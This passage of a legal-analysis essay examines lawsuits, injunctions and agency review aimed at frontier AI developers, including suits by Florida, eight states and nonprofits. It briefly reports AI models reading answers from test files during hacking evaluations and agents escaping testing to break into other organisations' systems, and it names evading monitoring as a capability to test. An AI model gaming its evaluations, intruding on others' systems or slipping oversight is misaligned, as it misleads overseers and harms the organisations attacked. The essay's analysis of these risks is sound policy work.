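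The plaintiff's lawyer would also question METR's independence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. It also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

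A developer's own statements are often easier to use, because American courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's out-of-court statements against it. These can include executives' public warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in self-improvement. OpenAI could not use the card as freely as a plaintiff could. To prove that the model was below High in self-improvement, the company would normally need a witness whom the plaintiff could cross-examine.

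The outcome can depend on how the duty is worded. If a developer must add safeguards when the horizon exceeds 40 hours, the plaintiff loses because METR's estimate is too uncertain to prove that the horizon is that long. If a developer may not release a model until it has shown that the horizon is below 40 hours, the same uncertainty would be strong evidence of a breach.

### Shifting the burden of proof

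European legislators have shifted the burden of proof in several places. For example, a developer must produce evidence about what its model can do to escape the AI Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, goes further for injured people. Suppose the Lisbon company's medical software, which runs on the invented developer's model, recommends the wrong dose and injures a patient. She can sue the company and, if the model was a defective component, the developer as well. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose the evidence they have, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets,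 and can require the defendants to present the evidence in an understandable form.

If a defendant refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. It must also do so if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

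Skipping the evaluation would not trigger a presumption, because no EU law required the evaluation and the developer cannot disclose a report that does not exist. The patient could instead ask for the company's internal test results. If those showed dosing errors before release, she might not need a presumption.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a draft in December 2025. A claimant needs to know whether her own country has finished, because she cannot rely on a directive against a private company until it has been put into national law. The Court of Justice held this in *Faccini Dori* (C-91/92, 1994), where a woman tried to cancel an English course under an EU directive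 that Italy had not yet put into law. A claimant in that position can ask the judge to read existing national law in line with the directive, or sue the state for her loss.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, and the breach was reasonably likely to have affected the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

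The withdrawal matters most to claimants whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as businesses. If the hypothetical developer's agents attacked a hospital in Lisbon, the hospital would have to prove under Portuguese law what the developer had done wrong and how that led to the attack. A Portuguese court also has less power than an American one to make the developer disclose its records.

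## Asking a judge to stop a model

A plaintiff who can prove a breach still has to act before the release. Civil cases often take more than a year to reach trial, and the hypothetical developer plans to release its model within weeks. An order to evaluate the model before release would be useless by the time of a verdict. The plaintiff would therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, and a judge would have to decide based on documents and perhaps a day or two of testimony.

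### What a plaintiff must show before trial

Federal judges apply the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). To get an order, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order (harm that money cannot repair), that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. Environmental groups in that case wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar exercises off southern California because the sound can injure whales. Lower courts had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required a likelihood, and lifted the disputed restrictions because it thought the Navy's need to train its crews plainly outweighed the risk to the whales. An AI developer could argue that the plaintiff has shown only a possibility of harm, and that the federal government's concern about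 losing ground to China outweighs it.

Federal agencies usually face the same test. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a looser test that lower courts had used when the National Labor Relations Board sought to have fired workers reinstated. Congress can relax the test by statute, as it has for the Federal Trade Commission, which does not have to prove irreparable harm separately.

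California judges weigh both how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more while the case continues. Public enforcers have an advantage under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over what a company could dump at its waste site. If a law specifically allows injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms.

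That presumption can support a drastic order. In 2020 the California attorney general and three cities sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as independent contractors. Before any trial, the judge ordered the companies to stop doing so, although they said complying would force them to rebuild their businesses. An appeals court upheld the order in October, but it never took effect because the courts had suspended it during the appeal and voters changed the law in November.

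In Florida, a private plaintiff seeking an injunction must show a substantial likelihood of success, irreparable harm, that damages would not be an adequate remedy, and that the injunction would benefit the public. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Attorney General James Uthmeier argues that he does not have to prove irreparable harm or that damages would be inadequate, because the state's consumer law expressly authorises injunctions.

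A private party that wins a preliminary injunction in California must also post a bond to cover the defendant's losses, up to a limit the judge sets, in case the order turns out to be wrong. Public bodies are exempt. On the earlier assumptions, a four-week delay to its model would cost the invented developer about $7.7 million. A freeze on several of the largest AI companies would cost far more than a nonprofit could guarantee, so a campaign group may have to wait for an order after trial, which needs no bond.

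### Florida's motion

Three groups of plaintiffs have asked state courts to restrict the development of new models.

| | Florida | Eight states | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filed** | 1 June 2026; injunction motion 28 September | 14 October 2026, in eight state courts | 12 November 2026, San Francisco |
| **Defendants** | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit |
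| **Grounds** | Consumer law, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Consumer law, public nuisance | California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), based on public nuisance |
| **Limit on development** | No new models without independent third-party guardrails and approval | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values | No new models until safety measures catch up |
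| **Reported status, early December** | No ruling on the motion | No ruling | No ruling |

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier sued OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. His *Complaint* (2026) relies on state law alone and cites federal children's privacy rules only as evidence of public policy. OpenAI nevertheless moved the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). She found that the defendants "clearly fail[ed] to satisfy the requirements" for federal jurisdiction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

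Much of the 39-page motion that followed concerns ChatGPT's users. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six requests. Besides the limit on new models, Florida wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop collecting data from children under 13 without notice, misrepresenting the product's safety, claiming that it has human attributes, and using it to prolong conversations. WPTV adds that the company would have to warn users at every login and stop the chatbot from using first-person language.

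The limit on new models doesn't closely match what Florida requested in its lawsuit. In June, the state asked for an end to deceptive practices, protection of children's data, damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, but it did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models. The US Supreme Court held in *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945) that an interim order should grant the same kind of relief that the plaintiff could win at trial, and a Florida judge might well agree. Florida could reply that it also asked for any other relief the court thinks appropriate, and that it accused OpenAI of failing to test ChatGPT adequately.

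Even so, the nuisance claim in the June complaint is about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and cognitive decline among users. A judge who believed all of it could order OpenAI to stop misleading Floridians without restricting its research. Public enforcers face an easier test, but Florida must still show that it is likely to succeed on a claim that justifies the particular order it seeks.

OpenAI had already paused the training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". A voluntary pause makes an order look less urgent, but it does not automatically defeat the request. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court required a defendant to make it absolutely clear that the conduct would not resume. That is a federal rule, but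 a Florida judge would have the same reason for doubt, since OpenAI has said it intends to resume.

### The eight states and the nonprofits

The eight states are Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want penalties, damages, changes to the chatbot, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm.

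These suits could end in a settlement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) cites a $16.7 billion settlement of social media addiction claims that three other states brought against Facebook. A judge can approve a settlement as a consent decree, an agreed order that courts enforce like any other. The decree may contain terms the judge could not have imposed after a trial. A consent decree is probably the most realistic way for the eight states to obtain any limit on self-improving models, though OpenAI would have to agree to the wording.

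The nonprofits are asking for a court order, not money. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI argue that the five companies' business practices are a public nuisance. They say the practices endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a compilation of press reports. They claim standing on the ground that they diverted resources. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, Hindustan Times reported.

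### What the executives' warnings prove

Florida and the nonprofits both cite 2026 incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. They also cite the developers' own leaders. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep the models under human control. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes Florida's claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

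The nonprofits also cite earlier statements. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* repeats Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and the 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 percent chance of disaster. The Irreplaceable Education Fund also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Anthropic's disclosure in its registration statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

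These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, which makes it harder for them to call a disaster unforeseeable. But they don't reliably show how likely a disaster is. Amodei's 25 percent is a personal guess about the future of AI in general. Christiano's warning is more useful to a plaintiff, because it concerns one company and the near future, and he added that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Altman's remark about the mast was a call for rules that bind everyone, so a judge would probably not treat it as agreement to limits that apply only to his own company.

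### A nuisance that has not happened yet

American courts sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it causes a disaster. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. Experts testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals, and that some of them could explode. The state's environmental agency had issued permits for the site, but after a 104-day trial the judge ordered the company to close it and remove the waste. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order because it thought serious harm was highly probable.

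Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test too strict. He would have plaintiffs prove a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is graver. That rule would greatly help the nonprofits, since the harm they fear is about as grave as possible. But with no agreed probability, a judge applying it could not say when the risk had fallen far enough to lift the order. The rule would also let an opponent of almost any new technology win by describing a terrible enough outcome.

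In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping mine waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, and nobody could say how dangerous the fibres were in drinking water. The trial judge shut the plant down at once, but a federal appeals court let it keep running and required the company to end the pollution within a reasonable time. On that precedent, a plaintiff seeking to stop an AI model would do better to ask for a safeguard by a set date than for an immediate halt.

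Florida has a harder precedent to overcome. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County claimed that gun makers had created a public nuisance and asked a judge to make them redesign their guns. A state appeals court rejected the claim because the makers did not control the people who misused the guns, and because the county was trying to regulate guns through the courts. That ruling binds trial judges throughout Florida unless their own appeals court disagrees. OpenAI can use it against claims about shootings, where a person pulled the trigger, but it is much less useful against claims about agents that OpenAI itself was running.

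### Whether judges should decide it at all

California judges can abstain from, or decline to hear, a UCL claim that would require them to set complex policy or do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a plaintiff accused nursing homes of providing too few hours of nursing. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because the judge would have had to work out staffing requirements across many homes, a task that belonged to the state's health department.

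The five AI companies will probably make the same argument, that a judge who froze development would have to decide how much safety is enough, for which models and for how long. They can add that California's governor vetoed a much milder restriction, SB 1047, in 2024. The nonprofits can answer that no California agency approves frontier models, so no one would decide the matter if the judge abstained. Most trial judges would probably still find a freeze too much like legislation. They would have less trouble enforcing the hypothetical developer's promise, because they would be applying a rule that the company wrote.

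Defendants will also rely on *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). Independent phone sellers complained that a mobile network was selling handsets below cost to sign up customers. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But it added that the legislature does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it, and let the sellers' unfairness claim continue. SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and reports, but it does not authorise those who do so to release any model they like. *Cel-Tech* therefore gives the companies little protection today. Florida's consumer law has a similar exemption for conduct that state or federal law specifically permits, so a federal statute authorising releases could help OpenAI in both states.

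### Speech, causation and competitors

A model is software, and American courts treat computer code as speech for some purposes. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine publisher posted a program that unlocked DVD copy protection. A federal appeals court in New York accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The same reasoning would support an order to hold back a model until someone tests it for dangerous abilities.

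Florida also wants an order against false safety claims, which would probably survive a First Amendment challenge because the amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The requested ban on first-person language is much more vulnerable, because the state would be choosing the chatbot's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but no higher court has settled the question.

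Causation is a bigger difficulty for the nonprofits. They have sued five companies with different models and safety records, and an attack by OpenAI's agents proves little about Google. Victims' families have a different causal problem, since a gunman, rather than the chatbot, inflicted the injury. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss private suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims.

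Any company that faces a halt will also say that its competitors would continue. The US government made a similar argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), that limiting emissions from new American cars would do little about climate change while other countries' emissions grew. The Supreme Court replied that a plaintiff can sue to reduce a risk even if the order would not remove it. But a judge weighing hardships may still ask what the public gains if one laboratory stops for six months and four others don't. The nonprofits partly avoided this problem by suing five at once, though a California order would not bind a laboratory in China. What competitors do matters far less when the plaintiff is suing over a broken promise, because a customer who relied on the company's assurance is no better off because a rival never gave one.

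### Writing an order that a judge can enforce

A judge can punish disobedience only if the order was clear. A trial judge fined a dockworkers' union $100,000 a day for disobeying an order to "comply with and to abide by" an arbitrator's award. In 1967 the Supreme Court threw out the ruling because the order did not specify what the union had to do. Federal and Florida court rules also require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring the reader to another document. An order to "comply with your safety framework" would fail that requirement.

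Even a clear order needs supervision. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2021), a federal judge used the UCL to stop Apple from preventing app developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on the resulting sales, compared with its usual 30 percent, and showed customers discouraging warnings. In 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court later upheld that finding but not every measure the judge had imposed in response. The judge had needed further hearings and internal documents to establish what Apple was doing. An AI developer could similarly comply on paper, for example by giving an evaluator a weaker version of the model, and the judge might not find out without an expert monitor.

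An injunction's effect also depends on which state's court issues it. Injunctions under the Florida statute are "effective throughout the state", according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, could argue that Florida has no authority over how it trains models elsewhere. If it won that argument, it could obey the order by withholding new models from Floridians, which would not stop agents from attacking computers over the internet. A California court has stronger authority over companies headquartered there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

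The penalties for disobeying an injunction can be small. In California, a public prosecutor can seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of a UCL injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If the invented developer released its model in defiance of an order and a court counted by the day, it would owe about $2.2 million for a full year, which its extra revenue from an early release would cover in eight or nine days. A judge can also jail someone who refuses to carry out a required act that is still possible, until that person complies. Managers may take that more seriously than a fine.

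### An order for the invented developer

The eight states' proposed limit would be nearly impossible to enforce. OpenAI would have to "ensure" alignment, but nobody has a test that can establish it, and people disagree about which values count as human ones. It is also unclear when a model becomes capable of improving itself, since developers already use AI systems to build new ones. If OpenAI trained such a model and swore that it was aligned, the states would have to prove the company wrong, and any reasonable doubt about the meaning of the order would protect OpenAI from contempt. Florida's version is better because a judge can check whether a third party has approved a model. But Florida would in effect be creating a licensing body without identifying it or giving it any criteria for approval.

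An order against the invented developer could be much narrower, because the company promised one evaluation of one model. Suppose that each side proposed evaluators and the judge chose Harbour Labs, an invented organisation with no financial interest in the developer. California's attorney general, suing under the UCL, could propose this:

> 1. The defendant shall not give anyone outside the company, except Harbour Labs, access to Model A (the model it trained for 90 days on 40,000 accelerators) or to any version it makes by training Model A further.
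>
> 2. Within five working days, the defendant shall hire Harbour Labs and give it 20 working days of access to the version the defendant intends to release, with and without its safety filters.
>
> 3. The defendant shall instruct Harbour Labs to test whether the model can give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out a cyberattack without human direction, or evade the defendant's monitoring. The defendant shall let Harbour Labs file its full report directly with the court, under seal, with a copy to the attorney general.
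>
> 4. Every 14 days, an officer of the defendant shall state under oath who outside the company has had access to the model.
>
> 5. Paragraph 1 ends when Harbour Labs has filed its report and the defendant has published a summary of the findings. If Harbour Labs has not filed the report within 60 days, and the defendant did not cause the delay, paragraph 1 ends on the 60th day.

A judge could decide whether the company had obeyed each of these terms without first defining safety. The order does not require the model to pass the evaluation, because the company promised an evaluation, not a particular result. If the report showed serious dangers, the attorney general would need to return to court with another commitment from the framework, such as a promise not to release a model above some level of ability.

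Paragraph 1, the ban on release, matters most if the developer appeals. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order to do something but not an order to refrain from doing it. An appeal would therefore suspend the duty to hire Harbour Labs but leave the ban in force unless a court lifted it, so the developer's quickest way to sell its model would be to give the evaluators access.

The order does not restrict what the developer does with the model internally, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during testing, before release was at issue. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. If the invented developer made a specific promise about those risks and broke it, the attorney general could ask the judge to add a paragraph to the order.

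## Reviewing an agency's technical judgment

Under the proposed order against the invented developer, the judge would not have to decide whether Model A is dangerous. A regulator with power over AI models would have to decide such questions, and a developer that disagreed could ask a court to review the decision. Judges separately review the agency's reading of the law, its findings of fact and its reasoning, and they are much stricter about the law than about the facts.

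Suppose the developer trains a smaller Model B with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 10 percent below the European threshold. The developer's 40,000 chips could do that in about five days at half their rated speed. The AI Act does not presume that a model this size poses systemic risk. But under Article 51, the model would still count as posing systemic risk if the European Commission decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Article 52 lets the Commission make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must consider criteria that include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. If it decided that Model B qualified, the developer would owe the act's heavier duties.

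The evidence about Model B is mixed. Harbour Labs gave it 100 hacking tasks and it completed 61, against 64 for the best models on the market. The developer's engineers say that in 22 of the 61 it found the answer in the test files and never did the task, which would leave 39. Harbour Labs did not check whether the leading models had done the same. A university team used different tasks and placed Model B well behind the leading models. The regulator relies on Harbour Labs' results and designates Model B as posing systemic risk.

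No American agency has this power, so in the American half of the example, Congress has copied Articles 51 and 52 and put a fictional federal agency in charge.

### What the statute means

In *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, Bolinder (2026) argues that before an American court asks whether an agency's decision was reasonable, it must identify the provision that gives the agency authority, decide how far that authority extends, and check that the agency stayed within it.

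For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after owners of herring boats objected to paying for the government observers they had to carry. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still draw on the agency's view, especially if it is thorough and consistent. Congress can also leave a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" limits. The judge then decides where that discretion ends and whether the agency used it sensibly.

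In Model B's case, the parties would argue about what "equivalent" means. The agency would say that matching the leading models at hacking is enough, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if it does other tasks badly. The developer would say that a model has to match the leaders overall, because the law compares general-purpose models and lists criteria such as the range of tasks a model can perform. The developer has the better argument on the wording. Before 2024 the agency could have won if its reading was reasonable, even if it wasn't the best one, but now it probably could not.

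Courts can still defer to an agency's reading of its own rules, but only under conditions that the Supreme Court tightened in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated, and he and the Department of Veterans Affairs disagreed about what "relevant" meant in one of its rules. The Court said a judge must first use every ordinary method of interpretation. If the rule is still ambiguous, the judge should defer to the agency's reading only if it is reasonable, represents the agency's official and considered position, draws on its expertise and does not take people by surprise. A lower court then decided the rule had only one reasonable meaning and ruled against Kisor without deferring to the department.

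Suppose the invented agency had a rule telling evaluators to count "completed" tasks. A judge might defer to guidance, published two years before the lawsuit, explaining that a task counts no matter how the model completes it. The judge would not defer to that explanation if the agency's lawyers first offered it in court.

An agency that relies on an old or general statute faces a further obstacle, the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to move electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables, which the agency had based on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act. Six justices required "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of such economic and political importance. A nationwide cap on training compute under a general consumer-safety law would almost certainly raise the same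 problem, though designating one model under an express power would not.

### How much proof a finding needs

Judges defer to the agency on questions of fact. They normally look only at the record, the evidence the agency had when it decided, and ask whether a reasonable person could have reached the same finding. What the agency has to prove depends on how Congress described the danger.

The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency gave refiners five years to cut the lead in gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Because people also absorb lead from food, and some children from old paint, the agency could not isolate the harm from car exhaust. Lead manufacturers and refiners said the law required proof of actual harm. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C.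 Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rule five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it, so the agency could act on a significant risk. No single study proved the agency's case, but the majority found it sufficient that theoretical calculations, studies of people in cities and two laboratory experiments all supported the same conclusion. Wright added that the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

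The dissenters thought the evidence too speculative. They stressed that every government department the EPA had asked for comments had criticised its health case.

Four years later, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost under a statute with different wording. *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, concerned OSHA's decision to cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the strong evidence came from exposures much higher than 10 parts per million. OSHA assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and chose the lowest limit it considered feasible.

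Five justices rejected the limit, though they did not agree on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that the agency first had to show a "significant risk" at the old limit that a lower one would reduce. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from inhaling gasoline vapour. Stevens did not demand precise figures, and he let the agency use cautious assumptions. OSHA did the risk assessment and adopted the same lower limit in 1987.

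An AI law worded like the workplace statute would be hard to apply without an agreed probability of disaster. The invented statute mostly avoids this problem because the agency only has to compare Model B with other models, which evaluators can do, though imperfectly.

Judges defer most when an agency has to predict something that nobody can yet observe. In *Baltimore G. & E. Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on nuclear waste. The rule told licensing boards to assume that permanent storage would release no radiation into the environment, although no permanent store existed. All eight justices who took part upheld the assumption, partly because the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and overestimated the releases at other stages. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science",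 within an agency's expertise, must generally be "at its most deferential". The Court repeated the phrase "most deferential" in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a proposed railway in Utah.

An AI agency would cite O'Connor's rule in court, but the rule would not cover all its findings, because she distinguished scientific predictions from simple findings of fact. The agency would be making a prediction if it found that Model B will help criminals. But it can check the logs to see whether the model opened the answer file in 22 tests, and a judge should expect the agency to get that right.

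### Should judges study the science?

The majority in the lead case included two judges who disagreed about how a court should handle technical evidence. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable", because judges with opposing views would each find a plausible but simplistic way to weigh the data. He wanted courts to focus on procedure instead, reasoning that if an agency had to disclose its evidence and reasoning, scientists and the public would catch errors that a judge would miss. He still accepted that a court could sometimes find a scientific decision irrational.

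Judge Harold Leventhal thought this came close to giving up judicial review, and summed up his own position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He argued that Congress had delegated broad powers to agencies on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He pointed out that judges already learned enough technology to decide patent cases, and said they needed only enough background to tell whether an agency's decision was rational. If that proved too hard, Congress could create specialised courts.

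The Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), another nuclear waste case. It held that judges generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. Bazelon lost again in *Baltimore Gas*, the second time the Court had reversed the D.C. Circuit over the same rule (McChesney 1983, *Vermont Yankee Revisited*). Leventhal's approach lasted longer. The D.C. Bar credits him as the main author of the requirements that agencies making rules disclose the data they rely on and answer significant public comments.

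A judge who tried to rescore Harbour Labs' hacking tests would probably make mistakes, as Bazelon feared. But judges need to know what cheating on a benchmark means to tell whether the agency answered the developer's main objection. Leventhal's approach suits the case better, because a judge could understand that objection in an afternoon, and the developer cannot count on outside scientists to check tests of a private model.

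### Whether the reasons hold up

The usual test of an agency's reasoning comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which fasten without buckling. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration expected the rule to save about 12,000 lives a year. In 1981, under a new president, the agency cancelled the rule before it took effect. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts in 99 percent of cars, mostly a type that people could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be sure the rule would do much good.

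The U.S. Supreme Court found the cancellation "arbitrary and capricious" under the standard Congress set for reviewing most agency decisions. A decision fails this standard if the agency considered factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because a detachable automatic belt keeps working until someone disconnects it, while a driver has to remember to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip.

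Pierce (2026), writing in The Regulatory Review, describes the two failures as ignoring an alternative and relying on a finding that the record contradicted. He also discusses the partial dissent by Justice William Rehnquist, who thought a new administration could weigh the costs and benefits differently. Rehnquist's view matters for AI because policy has changed sharply between presidents. But the majority reviewed the cancellation under the same standard as a new rule. An agency that scrapped an AI safety rule would therefore have to explain itself as fully as one that adopted it, though judges are more lenient when an agency has never made a rule.

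When a court rejects an agency's reasoning, the ruling often only delays the agency. After *State Farm*, the government adopted a new rule on automatic protection and began phasing it in on 1 September 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

The invented agency could lose in the same way. A judge would probably send the designation back if the agency ignored the university's study or the 22 disputed tasks. The agency has a good answer on the tasks, though. A model that breaks into the answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, shows some of the hacking ability at issue. Counting every success also treats Model B and its rivals alike, whereas the developer's figure of 39 excludes cheating from only one side of the comparison. If the agency had given these reasons in writing when it made its decision, most judges would uphold the finding even if they preferred the university's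 tests. Reasons its lawyers first thought of during the lawsuit would not count, because a court reviews the reasons the agency gave at the time.

The developer might also complain that the agency never showed it Harbour Labs' report, but that argument is weaker in the United States than it sounds. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), a federal agency ordered a steel company to take back responsibility for its pension plans, and an appeals court objected that the company had not seen the agency's evidence or been given a proper chance to answer it. The Supreme Court reversed, relying on *Vermont Yankee*. Unless the statute or the agency's own rules required a hearing, the developer would need to show that the Constitution required one.

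### Manifest error in Europe

In the European Union, the developer would have two months to challenge the designation in the General Court. It must wait for the Commission's decision before suing, because the scientific panel's alert is not binding. EU courts let companies challenge decisions addressed to others. National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026) describes a February judgment that lets a company sue over a binding decision of the European Data Protection Board, even though the board addresses its decisions to national authorities.

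European judges interpret the law for themselves and never had a rule like *Chevron*, so the argument about "equivalent" would go much as it would in America. But when they review a complex technical assessment by the Commission, they look for a "manifest error", a mistake serious enough to make the assessment implausible. They compensate for this light review by enforcing procedural requirements strictly.

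Those demands come from *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991). The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and asked for an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if nobody in the European Community made an equivalent. The Commission consulted a group of experts and refused. The Court of Justice found that the experts lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geography, that the university had had no opportunity to put its case, and that the Commission had not explained itself adequately. The Court said that procedural rights are of "even more fundamental importance" when an institution has discretion, so the Commission must examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. This emphasis on procedure is similar to Bazelon's.

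The Court moved closer to Leventhal in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005). Tetra Laval dominated carton packaging, and Sidel made equipment for plastic bottles. The Commission had blocked their merger because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to win the market for bottling machines. The Court accepted that the Commission had some discretion in economic matters, but said that judges must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. The Court ruled against the Commission, whose forecast needed especially convincing evidence because the chains of cause and effect were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish".

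That description fits most predictions about AI. A developer would cite *Tetra Laval* whenever the Commission relied on a long chain of cause and effect to predict what a model might do.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

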